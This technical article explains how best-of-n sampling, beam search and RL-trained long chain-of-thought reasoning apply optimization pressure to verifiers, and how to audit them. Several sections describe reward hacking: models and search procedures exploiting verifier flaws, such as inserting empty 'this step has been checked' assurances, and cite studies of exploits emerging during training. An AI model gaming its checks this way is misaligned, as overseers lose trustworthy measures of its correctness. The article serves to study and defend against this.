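# Where optimization pressure lands in best-of-n sampling, tree search and long chain-of-thought reasoning

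## Three ways of spending compute on an answer

Test-time scaling is the practice of improving a language model's answers by using more computation on each question instead of building a larger model. A language model writes text piece by piece, drawing each piece from a probability distribution, so sixteen runs on the same question can produce sixteen different solutions, some right and some wrong. The extra computation helps if some process then favours the right ones.

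Three methods are in common use. Best-of-n sampling draws n complete answers and returns the one with the highest score. Verifier-guided tree search builds answers in steps and continues only the partial answers that score well; beam search is its simplest form. In long chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Models learn to do this mainly through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, call this trained behaviour internal scaling, and sampling or search with a fixed model external scaling. Today's reasoning models rely on internal scaling. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the first results that convinced the company came in mid-2023.

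All three methods need a generator, the language model that writes candidate answers or reasoning steps, and a verifier, which is anything that scores or accepts them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) sorts verifiers by what they compare a response with. An answer checker extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference. An execution-based checker runs the response, for instance a program against unit tests or a formal proof in a proof checker. A model-based verifier is a language model prompted to act as a judge or trained to give scores.

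### A score is not correctness

The running example is a short problem from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. What is the numerator? If the numerator is x, then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 2(3x − 7) = 6x − 14, and x = 14. An easy mistake is to expand 2(3x − 7) as 6x − 7, which gives x = 7.

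Suppose the verifier is a crude program that accepts any response with the reference answer, 14, anywhere in it. It accepts the right solution, but it also accepts the wrong one if the response goes on to work out the denominator, because 3 × 7 − 7 is 14. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts is an accepted error (also called a false positive). The same program rejects a correct response that spells the answer out as "fourteen".

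*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses two indicators to separate acceptance from correctness. R is 1 if the verifier accepts a response and 0 otherwise, and c is 1 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise. An accepted error has R = 1 and c = 0. A procedure that uses only R cannot distinguish an accepted error from an accepted correct response.

Whether a response counts as correct depends partly on the standard chosen. A response might write 5x = 6x + 14, get x = −14, and then drop the minus sign because numerators "should be positive". Its final answer is right, but two of its steps are wrong. That is acceptable to someone who only needs the number, but not to a teacher. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) therefore count such cases separately as trace errors, meaning mistakes in the reasoning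 behind a correct final answer. Below, "accepted error" means a wrong final answer unless the text names a different standard.

### The fraction problem under each scheme

**Best-of-16.** A user with a new question has no answer key, so the verifier is usually a learned model, although programs can be checked with unit tests. Suppose ten of the sixteen answers are 14, which is correct, four are 7, one is 35 because the generator reported the denominator, and one is 14/11 because it subtracted in the wrong order. The sample covers the problem, meaning that it contains at least one correct answer. If the verifier gives a tidy solution ending in 7 a score of 0.94 and the best solution ending in 14 a score of 0.92, the system returns 7, even though most of the sixteen answers were correct.

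Other selection rules would have chosen the right answer, 14. Majority voting ignores scores and returns the most frequent answer. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses a weighted version of best-of-n that adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer. Here, ten fairly good scores for 14 would add up to more than four for 7. The same verifier's errors can therefore do more or less damage depending on how the selection rule uses its scores.

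**Beam search.** Snell and colleagues describe a procedure with N candidates and a beam width M. Suppose N = 16 and M = 4. The generator writes sixteen versions of the first line of a solution, the verifier scores them, and the search keeps the best N/M = 4. The generator then writes four versions of the next line for each of these, which makes sixteen partial answers again, and the cycle repeats. If the solution takes five lines, the search makes four such cuts and then chooses among sixteen complete answers. The generator has written 80 lines, as many as for sixteen separate five-line solutions, but the search has used the verifier's scores to select five times instead of once.

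In the fraction example, this matters at the fourth line, where partial answers with 6x − 14 compete with partial answers with 6x − 7. If the verifier scores those with 6x − 7 higher and they take all four places, the right answer survives only if a later line corrects the slip. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that once a search has cut every path leading to a correct answer, no later computation can recover it. Cutting is safe only with a check that never rejects a path that could still succeed, and learned scores generally don't guarantee this. Best-of-n avoids this risk because it completes every candidate before scoring any of them.

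**One long chain of thought.** The model writes a single response. It sets up the equation, makes a mistake and gets 7. It then substitutes 7 back in, gets 7/14 = 1/2 instead of 2/5, rechecks the expansion and ends at 14. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) includes a real example in which a model halfway through its algebra writes "wait" several times and starts over. Nothing outside the model scores the response. The substitution resembles verification and may serve the same purpose, but the model generates it like the rest of the response and can omit it or get it wrong.

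The selection took place earlier, in training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term from the *Tulu 3* paper (2024), makes a model's sampled responses more likely when an automated check accepts them. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, sampling sixteen responses to each question. Rule-based checks scored the final answer and the format, with equal weight, but not the content of the reasoning. Each update shifted the model towards the responses that scored above the average for their question. An update covered 32 questions, or 512 responses, and training ran for 10,400 updates, for a total of about 5.3 million scored responses.

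Best-of-16 and RLVR both begin with sixteen attempts at one question. Best-of-16 returns one attempt and leaves the model unchanged, while RLVR discards the attempts and keeps the change in the model. The trained model keeps habits that were associated with reward on the training questions, such as substituting an answer back or starting over. Habits that aren't useful can also be associated with reward. Under the crude checker that looks for 14 anywhere, for example, a habit of mentioning many numbers would also have earned reward.

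| Scheme | What it selects | Score that selects | How many times | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | One of 16 complete answers | Verifier's score for the whole answer | Once per question | When the user asks |
| Beam search, N = 16, M = 4 | Partial answers, then one complete answer | Step scores, then a score for the whole answer | Four cuts and one final choice for a five-line solution | When the user asks |
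| Long chain of thought | Habits of the model | Automated check of training responses | 10,400 updates for DeepSeek-R1-Zero; none per question | During training |

Real systems often combine these methods. For example, someone can sample sixteen long chains from an RLVR-trained model and keep the one a reward model scores highest. This applies optimization pressure from two scores, the RLVR reward during training and the reward model's score at inference, and the two probably have different errors.

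### What a step score can mean

Beam search needs scores for unfinished solutions, and these scores are harder to define than scores for final answers. The usual starting point is to distinguish outcome supervision, which is feedback on the final result only, from process supervision, which is feedback on the individual reasoning steps. Lightman and colleagues use both terms for training a verifier, whereas *DeepSeekMath* (2024) uses them for training the generator, which receives either one reward at the end of its response or one at the end of each step. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned under outcome supervision.

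A process reward model (PRM) is a learned verifier that scores each reasoning step. The term can refer to two kinds of verifier, which Uesato and colleagues distinguish. They trained one on labels for whether the steps so far are correct, and another to predict, after every step, whether the full solution would end in the reference answer. A high score from the first means that the reasoning contains no mistake yet, while a high score from the second means that the solution will probably reach the reference answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reserves the name PRM for a verifier that judges correctness and calls one that predicts success a value model.

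The fraction problem shows that a step's correctness differs from its chance of leading to the right answer, because only the latter depends on which generator continues the solution. The line 5x = 6x − 7 is wrong, but a generator that usually checks its answer by substitution will often recover from it, so the path may keep a fair chance of success. Squaring both sides of x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 is a valid step, but it introduces a second candidate, 14/11, for which the fraction equals −2/5, and a generator that doesn't check the candidates may give 14/11 as its answer.

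Each meaning also leaves a different fault unpenalized. A judge of correctness finds no false step in a response that restates the problem forever, even though the response never answers it. A predictor of success may not mark down a flawed line if the solutions containing it tend to reach the right number anyway. The predictor seems better suited to search. Hariri and colleagues note that if a search commits to one partial answer and returns one completion of it, the ideal score is the expected quality of that completion. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) similarly objects that ordinary reward models may overlook where an incomplete path is heading. A judge of correctness is more useful to someone who wants sound reasoning.

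In practice, PRM labels blur the line between a step's correctness and its chance of leading to the right answer. Human annotation is expensive, so many developers label a step by having a model finish the solution from that point several times and counting how often the result is right. Zhang and colleagues used eight completions per step. Their "hard" labels counted a step as correct if any completion reached the right answer, and their "soft" labels gave the share that did. Both kinds of label reflect whether the model can succeed from that step, but a model trained on them is still called a PRM. The verifier that Snell and colleagues call a PRM is one example, and *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the step score as the probability of a correct final answer given the steps so far. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*,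 acknowledge both usages and choose correctness. Human labels can also involve a judgement about later steps. The annotators working for Uesato and colleagues marked a step as a major mistake if its content was wrong or if nobody could reach the solution without undoing it. The source of a PRM's labels is therefore a better guide to what its score means than the name is.

Under either meaning, the label applies to the path up to a step. A step that follows correctly from a false line is not clearly correct or incorrect on its own, so *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) assigns correctness to the whole path so far.

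The meaning of a step score also affects how to combine step scores into one score for an answer. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step probabilities, which gives the probability that every step is correct. Five steps at 0.95 come to 0.77 and ten come to 0.60, so a longer solution scores lower even if its steps are equally sound. Snell and colleagues use the score at the last step, which makes sense for a predictor of success because the last prediction is based on everything before it.

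### The hypothesis and the order of the checks

Optimization pressure is how strongly a procedure shifts outputs towards higher scores, whether by choosing among samples or by training. The hypothesis is that this pressure favors outputs that exploit errors in whichever score is used for selection. In best-of-n sampling these should be errors in the scores for complete answers, and in beam search errors in the scores for steps. In long chain-of-thought reasoning they should be errors in the check used during training. That check is usually absent when the model is in use, so inspecting the running system would not reveal the faulty check, even though the model would still have the habits it rewarded.

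Moya and colleagues make a good argument for this in the case of training. RLVR maximizes the probability that a response is accepted, and that probability is the same whatever share of the accepted responses is correct. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study of flawed verifiers, states that "the reward implementation becomes the optimization target". One possible result is over-optimization, the stage at which the verifier's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Another is verifier hacking, which means gaining approval through the verifier's flaws instead of by doing the intended task.

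The argument has limits. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which are unrelated to a response's content, from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the response, such as its format. Training can teach a model to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. Random errors can still distort best-of-n, because the highest of sixteen noisy scores is likely to be inflated by chance. Some failures also have nothing to do with selection. All sixteen answers may be wrong, or the model may have picked up a bad habit from ordinary text before any verifier scored it. Evidence for the hypothesis has to show that wrong answers become more common as the pressure rises, and that the increase occurs where the score is mistaken.

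This suggests an order of work for anyone choosing or repairing such a system. The first step is to measure how strongly each scheme selects, because the same flaw matters more under more pressure. The second is to audit the verifier on the kind of output it will score. Those two results help set the number of samples for best-of-n, then the width of a tree search and how far to trust its step scores. For a model with long chains of thought, the next step is to examine whether its training turned the check's errors into habits, and then to test whether more thinking produces more shortcuts. The choice between process and outcome supervision depends on all of these results. Finding the failing component in a combined system comes last, because it requires knowing how each part fails alone.

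## Measuring how strongly each scheme selects

The usual measure of optimization pressure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares what the generator would write unaided with what the scheme returns. Let p(y) be the probability that the generator writes response y when asked once, and q(y) the probability that the whole scheme returns it. Then, summing over all possible responses,

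KL = Σ q(y) log₂ [q(y) / p(y)]

The ratio q(y)/p(y) is the factor by which the scheme makes y more likely, and KL is the average logarithm of that factor over the responses the scheme returns. With base-2 logarithms, KL is measured in bits, and each bit represents a doubling of likelihood. For example, a scheme that always returns the same response, which the generator would write one time in eight, has a KL of 3 bits. Many papers use natural logarithms, which give KL in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. KL measures how far the scheme moves the outputs from the generator's distribution and does not measure their quality.

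To see what these numbers mean for a flawed verifier, suppose it gives its top score to any four-line solution in which every line ends with "this step has been checked", whether or not the answer is correct. The generator ends the first line this way one time in ten, and each later line one time in ten when all the earlier lines end this way, so one solution in 10,000 exploits the flaw. Suppose also that all such solutions are wrong.

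### Best-of-n sampling

For best-of-n, KL has a simple formula. Rank the generator's responses by score, and let u be the share of them that score no higher than a given response. For a single draw, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, high values are more likely, by the factor n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that factor gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

in nats, or log₂ n − 1.44(n − 1)/n in bits. The factor never exceeds n, so best-of-16 can't make any response more than sixteen times likelier.

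The formula is exact if scores never tie and every response is so improbable that the same text never appears twice. Many papers treated it as exact in general until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. They also showed that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. The error is usually small for long written solutions but may not be for short answers. For the question "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already too high at about 20 samples. With a pass/fail verifier, the true KL levels off as n grows. If half of the generator's programs pass the unit tests, choosing a passing one contributes at most 1 bit of KL, however many programs the system samples.

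The chance that at least one of n solutions exploits the flaw is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. Because the verifier gives such a solution its top score, this is also the chance that best-of-n returns one.

| n | KL by the formula (bits) | Chance of returning a solution that exploits the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.04% |
| 16 | 2.6 | 0.16% |
| 400 | 7.2 | 3.9% |
| 10,000 | 11.8 | 63% |

At n = 16, a single user will probably never see the flaw, but a service answering a million questions a day would return about 1,600 flawed solutions, compared with 100 if it drew one answer per question. At n = 10,000, the flaw is more likely than not to decide the result, though 37% of samples contain no example of it. Raising the chance that a sample contains the flaw to 95% takes about 30,000 draws.

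A measured KL may give little warning of this. Beirami and colleagues give an example with five possible outputs, in which the highest-scoring one has probability 1 in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. KL levels off near 2 bits because the scheme soon returns the best of the four common outputs almost every time. It rises again only as n approaches 10,000 and the rare output starts to appear. If the rare output is an exploit, a level KL does not show that drawing more samples is harmless.

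### Beam search

In beam search, the maximum shift grows with the number of cuts. Suppose that b of K candidates survive each cut, and that the generator writes a particular first line with probability p. On average, K × p of the K candidates are copies of that line. Even if every copy survives, the copies fill an average of K × p of the b places, so a survivor picked at random is that line with probability at most K × p/b. One cut can therefore make a line at most K/b times as likely, a shift of log₂(K/b) bits. Each survivor then produces K/b new candidates, and the next cut can multiply the probability by up to the same factor, so t cuts allow a shift of at most t × log₂(K/b) bits.

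With K = 64 and b = 8, each cut allows up to 3 bits, so ten cuts allow up to 30. Choosing the best of the last eight survivors can add up to 3 more. Selecting the best of 64 complete answers allows at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits, and the formula above lowers that to 4.6. Both methods require about the same amount of generation, but 6 bits can at most make a one-in-64 solution the usual output, while 30 bits could do so for a solution the generator writes once in a billion attempts. For the smaller search described earlier, with sixteen candidates and four survivors, the ceiling is 12 bits, with 2 from each of the four cuts and 4 from the final choice.

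These figures are upper bounds, not measured values. If all 64 candidates continue with the same line, 5x = 6x − 14, the cut adds 0 bits. If the line has two equally likely forms, the cut can add at most 1 bit. Much of a routine solution probably offers this little choice. A verifier that scored at random would leave the generator's distribution unchanged, although the upper bound would still be 30 bits.

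The true value is hard to obtain because the probability that a search returns a particular text is hard to calculate. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore reports only upper bounds for its search, which keeps one of K continuations after every 16 tokens (word pieces). Converted to bits, the bounds are about 4, 14, 26 and 40 for K = 2, 4, 8 and 16. They come from a theorem by Beirami and colleagues, which multiplies the best-of-n formula by the number of 16-token blocks in the response. Best-of-16 over complete answers has a bound of 2.6 bits, about a fifteenth of the bound for the block-by-block search with K = 16.

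Whether a search uses this room to reach the flaw depends on the scores for unfinished solutions. Take a search that writes sixteen versions of each line and keeps the best one:

- **The step score rises with every assurance.** At each line, the chance that at least one of the sixteen versions contains the assurance is 81%. The chance of getting all four is 0.81⁴, or about 44%. Sixteen complete solutions gave 0.16%.
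- **The score reacts only to the full set of four.** The first three cuts then do nothing to favour the assurances, and the chance is about 0.08%, half that of best-of-16.
- **The step score marks down an assurance with no working behind it.** The search drops these paths early, and the flaw in the final score hardly matters.

So step scores lead a search to a rare exploit when the exploit consists of fairly common pieces that each raise the score. The same mechanism makes search efficient at finding good answers. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), which introduced block-by-block selection, reports that this method needs a much smaller K to reach rewards similar to those of whole-answer selection.

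### Reinforcement learning

In RLVR, each update starts from the model that the previous update produced, so small shifts can compound. If thirteen stretches of training each doubled the probability of the flawed solution, it would rise from one in 10,000 to about 80%. Every sample drawn after training reflects the whole shift, and the number of samples per question doesn't limit how large that shift can become.

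The shift is easier to measure than that of a search, at least for someone who has both the trained and the original model. They can sample responses from the trained model, compute the probability of each under the trained and the original model, and average the logarithm of the ratio. The comparison has to use the original model because the reference model may change during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) replaced its reference model with a more recent copy when KL spiked during long runs. A KL logged after such a reset measures the distance from that copy and may leave out most of the change since the start.

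A per-token average can also mislead. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared models before and after RLVR, token by token. The two models' predictions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions under one training recipe and more than 98% under another, but the few differences accounted for the improvement. With the second recipe, inserting about 38 of the trained model's token choices into each of the original model's responses raised accuracy on a mathematics competition from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's level. A harmful habit could also depend on only a few tokens. *RL's Razor* (2025) argues that training on a model's own samples favours solutions close in KL to the original, so a modest total shift is expected and isn't by itself reassuring.

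Suppose the check used in training accepts the solution with four assurances. When the model samples that solution, how strongly training reinforces it depends on the other responses to the same question. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model against language-model judges, with eight responses per question and rewards scaled within each group. With this scaling, the only accepted response in a group gets a weight of about 2.5, but if six are accepted, each gets about 0.5. Exploits took hold only on hard questions, where an exploit is often the only response to earn a reward.

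In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, however, one hit was far from enough. About one in 10,000 of the base model's responses (19 of 174,760) matched a known exploit pattern, but runs with no added exploits showed no exploitation within 300 updates, or 76,800 responses. When they planted exploits beforehand through fine-tuning, a pattern appeared in between 234 and 804 rewarded responses before its share of the model's test answers clearly rose.

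A run of 76,800 responses would contain about eight examples of the one-in-10,000 flaw. The 5.3 million responses used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero would contain about 530, even if the flaw never became more common. That count falls within the range above, but results from a small model with planted exploits are weak evidence about a large run where the flaw appears about once every twenty updates and its effects may fade in between. Factors besides frequency also matter. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes. The initial rate of exploits did not determine when they came to dominate, and the number of samples per question, the learning rate and the order of the questions all changed the timing.

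### Why equal KL need not mean equal harm

It is tempting to put all three schemes on one KL scale and read off which is riskiest. The classic test of this idea is Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a large "gold" reward model define true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimized GPT-3-based generators against these, either by best-of-n, with n as high as 60,000 (about 14 bits), or by reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of KL in nats, they fitted the gain in true quality as

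best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α describes the initial gain, β describes how strongly over-optimization erodes it, and both have separate values for each method. True quality rose and then fell under both methods, but reinforcement learning needed far more KL for the rise and for the fall. Its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while that of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted true quality against the smaller reward model's score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. They concluded that KL is useful for comparing settings of one method but not for comparing methods.

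The experiment predates today's reasoning models and used rewards learned from preferences, so its curves are mainly of historical interest, but the explanation still holds. Changes unrelated to the reward add KL without doing damage, and a small, targeted change can do a lot of damage while adding little KL. The one-in-10,000 flaw shows how much outcomes can differ at similar KL. All three rows below have a KL of about 2.6 bits.

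| What changed | Solutions exploiting the flaw | Average of q/p over returned responses |
|---|---|---|
| A trained model always opens with a phrase it used to choose one time in six | 0.01% | 6 |
| Best-of-16 with the flawed verifier | 0.16% | 8 |
| A trained model writes the flawed solution far more often and is otherwise unchanged | 26% | about 680 |

The third case stands out in the last column because that column averages the ratio itself, while KL averages the ratio's logarithm, which shrinks very large ratios. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis of imperfect reward models on this average ratio. A verifier's average error on returned responses is at most its root-mean-square error on unaided ones multiplied by the square root of the average ratio. That multiplier is about 3 for best-of-16 and about 26 for the third case. A verifier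 that seems accurate on ordinary samples may therefore be inaccurate on responses that selection has made thousands of times more likely.

KL does limit the possible benefit. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models true quality as normally distributed across unaided responses, with standard deviation σ. A shift of K nats can then raise average quality by at most σ√(2K), which is 1.9σ for best-of-16. The verifier's training data impose a second limit. For a reward model trained on M pairwise comparisons, K in that expression can't usefully exceed log(1 + 2M), even if every comparison is relevant to the question. With 300,000 comparisons, the largest number in the paper's experiments, that is about 19 bits. The wide beam search allows 30 bits, well beyond the point where such a verifier's training data could support any further gain.

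## Auditing the verifier before relying on it

A verifier's average accuracy is the share of responses it classifies correctly. This is a poor guide to how well a best-of-n system performs, because users see only the highest-scoring responses, and a verifier can misjudge those while being right about nearly all the others. Suppose a verifier is perfect except for the one-in-10,000 flaw described above. It classifies 99.99% of individual responses correctly, yet best-of-10,000 returns a wrong answer 63% of the time.

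Ordinary verifier errors can also leave most accepted answers wrong on a hard question, even when the verifier's average accuracy is high. The true acceptance rate, τ, is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct response, and the false acceptance rate, f, is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. With τ = 0.95 and f = 0.05, the verifier is 95% accurate on any mixture of right and wrong responses. If the generator answers a hard question correctly one time in fifty, 20 out of 1,000 responses are correct and 980 are wrong. The verifier accepts 19 of the correct responses and 49 of the wrong ones, so only 28% of the accepted answers are correct.

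### The success formula and the precision ceiling

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives how often such a system succeeds. The generator writes N responses to one question, and the system returns a randomly chosen accepted one. If the verifier accepts none, the attempt counts as a failure. Let p be the probability that a single response is correct. Then

a = τp is the probability that a response is correct and accepted

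s = a + f(1 − p) is the probability that a response is accepted at all

The verifier rejects all N responses with probability (1 − s)ᴺ. Otherwise the system returns an accepted response, which is correct with probability a/s however many others passed. Multiplying the two parts gives

S = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and S approaches a/s. This limit is the precision ceiling, the share of accepted answers that are correct. For τ = 0.95 and f = 0.05, the ceiling is about 83% (0.19/0.23) when one response in five is correct and about 28% (0.019/0.068) when one in fifty is correct.

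| N | Coverage, p = 1/5 | Success, p = 1/5 | Coverage, p = 1/50 | Success, p = 1/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 19% | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 59% | 54% | 8% | 7% |
| 16 | 97% | 81% | 28% | 19% |
| 64 | 100% | 83% | 73% | 28% |
| 256 | 100% | 83% | 99% | 28% |

Coverage here is the chance that at least one of the N responses is correct. With a few samples, success stays close to coverage, so the verifier looks almost perfect. On the hard question, going from 64 to 256 samples raises coverage from 73% to 99% but leaves success unchanged.

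The ceiling is easier to reason about as odds. The odds that an accepted answer is correct are p/(1 − p) times τ/f, and τ/f is 19 for this verifier. On the hard question, accepting every correct response would raise the ceiling only from 28% to 29%. To reach 90%, f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%. Work on the verifier should therefore usually focus on rejecting wrong answers, unless it rejects so many right ones that sampling takes too much compute.

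Single-number summaries do not show this dependence on p. Youden's index, J = τ − f, is 0.90 for this verifier on both questions. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that accept-or-reject sampling can add at most p(1 − p)J/s to the generator's own accuracy, which is 63 percentage points on the easier question and 26 on the harder one.

The formula applies to one question at a time and assumes that the responses are independent. Iyengar notes that near-duplicate answers break this assumption and may bias the result, especially at large N.

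### What the ROC curve adds

Many verifiers return a score, so someone has to choose a threshold for acceptance. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the τ and f that each threshold gives, with τ against f, from strict thresholds at the bottom left to lenient ones at the top right. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *ROC-n-reroll* that, for a given question, this curve and the generator's accuracy p fully determine the accuracy of best-of-n. The same is true of rejection sampling, which draws responses until one scores above the threshold.

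As the threshold gets stricter, both rates approach zero and their ratio approaches m, the slope of the curve at its bottom-left corner. Both methods converge to an accuracy of mp/(mp + 1 − p) as the number of samples grows. If some correct answers outscore every wrong one, the curve starts above zero and the limit is 100%. The verifier with the one-in-10,000 flaw gives its very highest scores only to wrong answers, so its curve starts flat and the limit is zero.

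Best-of-2 accuracy depends instead on the area under the whole curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. The accuracy is p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUC. If one response in five is correct, the flawed verifier has an AUC of about 0.9999. AUC therefore predicts best-of-2 accuracy well but is a poor guide to best-of-1,000.

Results from small pilots have the same weakness. Dorner and colleagues proved that accuracy at small n is compatible with almost any accuracy at large n. When they used Qwen3-1.7B as the generator on a grade-school mathematics problem, different verifiers gave almost the same best-of-n accuracy up to n = 3 and then diverged.

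The curve's shape also shows when more samples can lower accuracy. If the curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right, a higher score always goes with equal or better odds of correctness. Extra samples then never lower accuracy, and rejection sampling does at least as well as best-of-n for the same average number of draws. That advantage fades at large n, and rejection sampling takes an unpredictable number of draws and is hard to run in parallel. When answers are either right or wrong, best-of-n can over-optimize only if the curve is not concave, which means that answers in some band of high scores are less likely to be correct than answers in a lower band.

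Only measurement can show whether a verifier's highest scores are its most reliable. Iyengar scored answers by combining many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the top-scored answers were right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers selected by language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same scorer reached only about 43%, which was less accurate than a single call to a judge.

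### Judges that share mistakes

A natural response to an unreliable judge is to add more judges. How much this helps depends on whether they make different mistakes. If two judges have false acceptance rates f₁ and f₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept a false claim with probability

f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two judges that accept 10% and 5% of false claims. Both would accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time if their errors were independent, but 5% of the time if their errors overlapped completely.

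In experiments on 15 models, choosing judges from different model families did little to stop both from accepting the same false claim. Simple classifiers, called probes, were trained to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both judges accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. It also depends on how often each judge errs on its own, so a judge that differs more isn't necessarily better.

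*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a larger panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. For k judges with average error correlation φ, the number of effectively independent votes is k/(1 + (k − 1)φ). With φ = 0.39, nine judges count as 2.2, and adding more similar judges could not raise the number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the figures may not carry over to mathematics, where answers are less debatable.

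However, models also make shared errors in mathematics. Iyengar found that majority voting over answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct stayed near 43% accuracy on the MATH benchmark, while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in the sample, reached 98%. On many problems, a wrong answer received more votes than the correct one. On MATH-500, a third of 11,015 wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language-model judges.

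Extra calls can even make matters worse. A majority vote over k calls has its own acceptance rates, Tₖ for correct answers and Fₖ for wrong ones. It lowers the precision ceiling exactly when

Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁

that is, when voting multiplies false acceptances by more than true ones. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised the pooled acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, though the average hardly moved, so the main loss was the cost of eight useless calls. On GPQA, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by 4.8 points at N = 64.

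Repeated judging is worth testing before relying on it. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports better selection among long agent runs from repeated evaluation, finer score scales and separate criteria. Repetition can average out a judge's random errors but cannot remove a mistake it makes every time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that pairwise correlations don't show how often all the models fail together. That rate needs to be measured separately. It was 5.2% for 17 models on MATH-500, so any method that picks one of their answers can be correct on at most 94.8% of the problems.

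### Labelling the accepted answers

The most useful way to audit a verifier is to label answers the system would return. This means drawing questions from the intended use, running the planned generator and verifier at the planned number of samples, and having a person or a trusted reference label the returned answers. If the number of samples isn't settled, it helps to label answers from several ranges of verifier score, because taking more samples shifts selection towards the highest-scoring answers.

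An audit should sample one accepted answer per question, because pooling all accepted answers gives easy questions too much weight. Suppose half of the questions have p = 1/5 and half have p = 1/50, with the verifier from the worked example. The precision ceilings are 83% and 28%, so a system with plenty of samples would be right on about 55% of questions. But the easy questions produce over three times as many accepted answers as the hard ones, so about 70% of the pooled answers are correct, and an audit that sampled from the pool would overstate the system's accuracy by 15 points.

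Results also need to be split by difficulty, which can be measured by the generator's success rate on each question. Difficulty affects the ceiling through p, and it may also change the verifier's error rates. On GPQA, Iyengar found that both acceptance rates of the judges varied with difficulty. A forecast from pooled rates put the gain from nine calls at 10 points, about twice the actual gain. A pooled AUC can mislead in the same way. For a verifier of software patches, AUC was 0.79 across all tasks but 0.75 within a task, because the verifier gave higher scores to easier tasks, which raised the pooled figure. The within-task AUC is the relevant one for best-of-n, which only compares answers to the same question.

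The number of labels an audit needs depends on the error rate it is meant to rule out. If a share e of the returned answers is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in m randomly chosen answers is (1 − e)ᵐ. For e = 1%, that chance falls below 5% at m = 299. Finding no errors in about 300 labeled answers therefore supports, at 95% confidence, the claim that the error rate is below 1%.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Labels needed |
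|---|---|
| Error share below 1%, no error found | about 300 |
| Error share below 1%, one error found | about 475 |
| Error share below 1%, two errors found | about 630 |
| Error share below 0.1%, no error found | about 3,000 |
| Error share below 1% in each of ten groups at once, no error found | about 530 per group |
| Precision near 83%, known to within 5 points either way | about 220 |

The number of labels has to be fixed in advance, because someone who keeps labelling until the result looks good will overstate the confidence. Each group that needs its own guarantee also needs its own labels. If 300 labels are split equally among ten score bands, a band with no errors among its 30 labels could still have an error rate of almost 10%. Exposing a bad verifier takes far fewer labels. If 17% of returned answers are wrong, 20 labels have a 98% chance of including at least one error.

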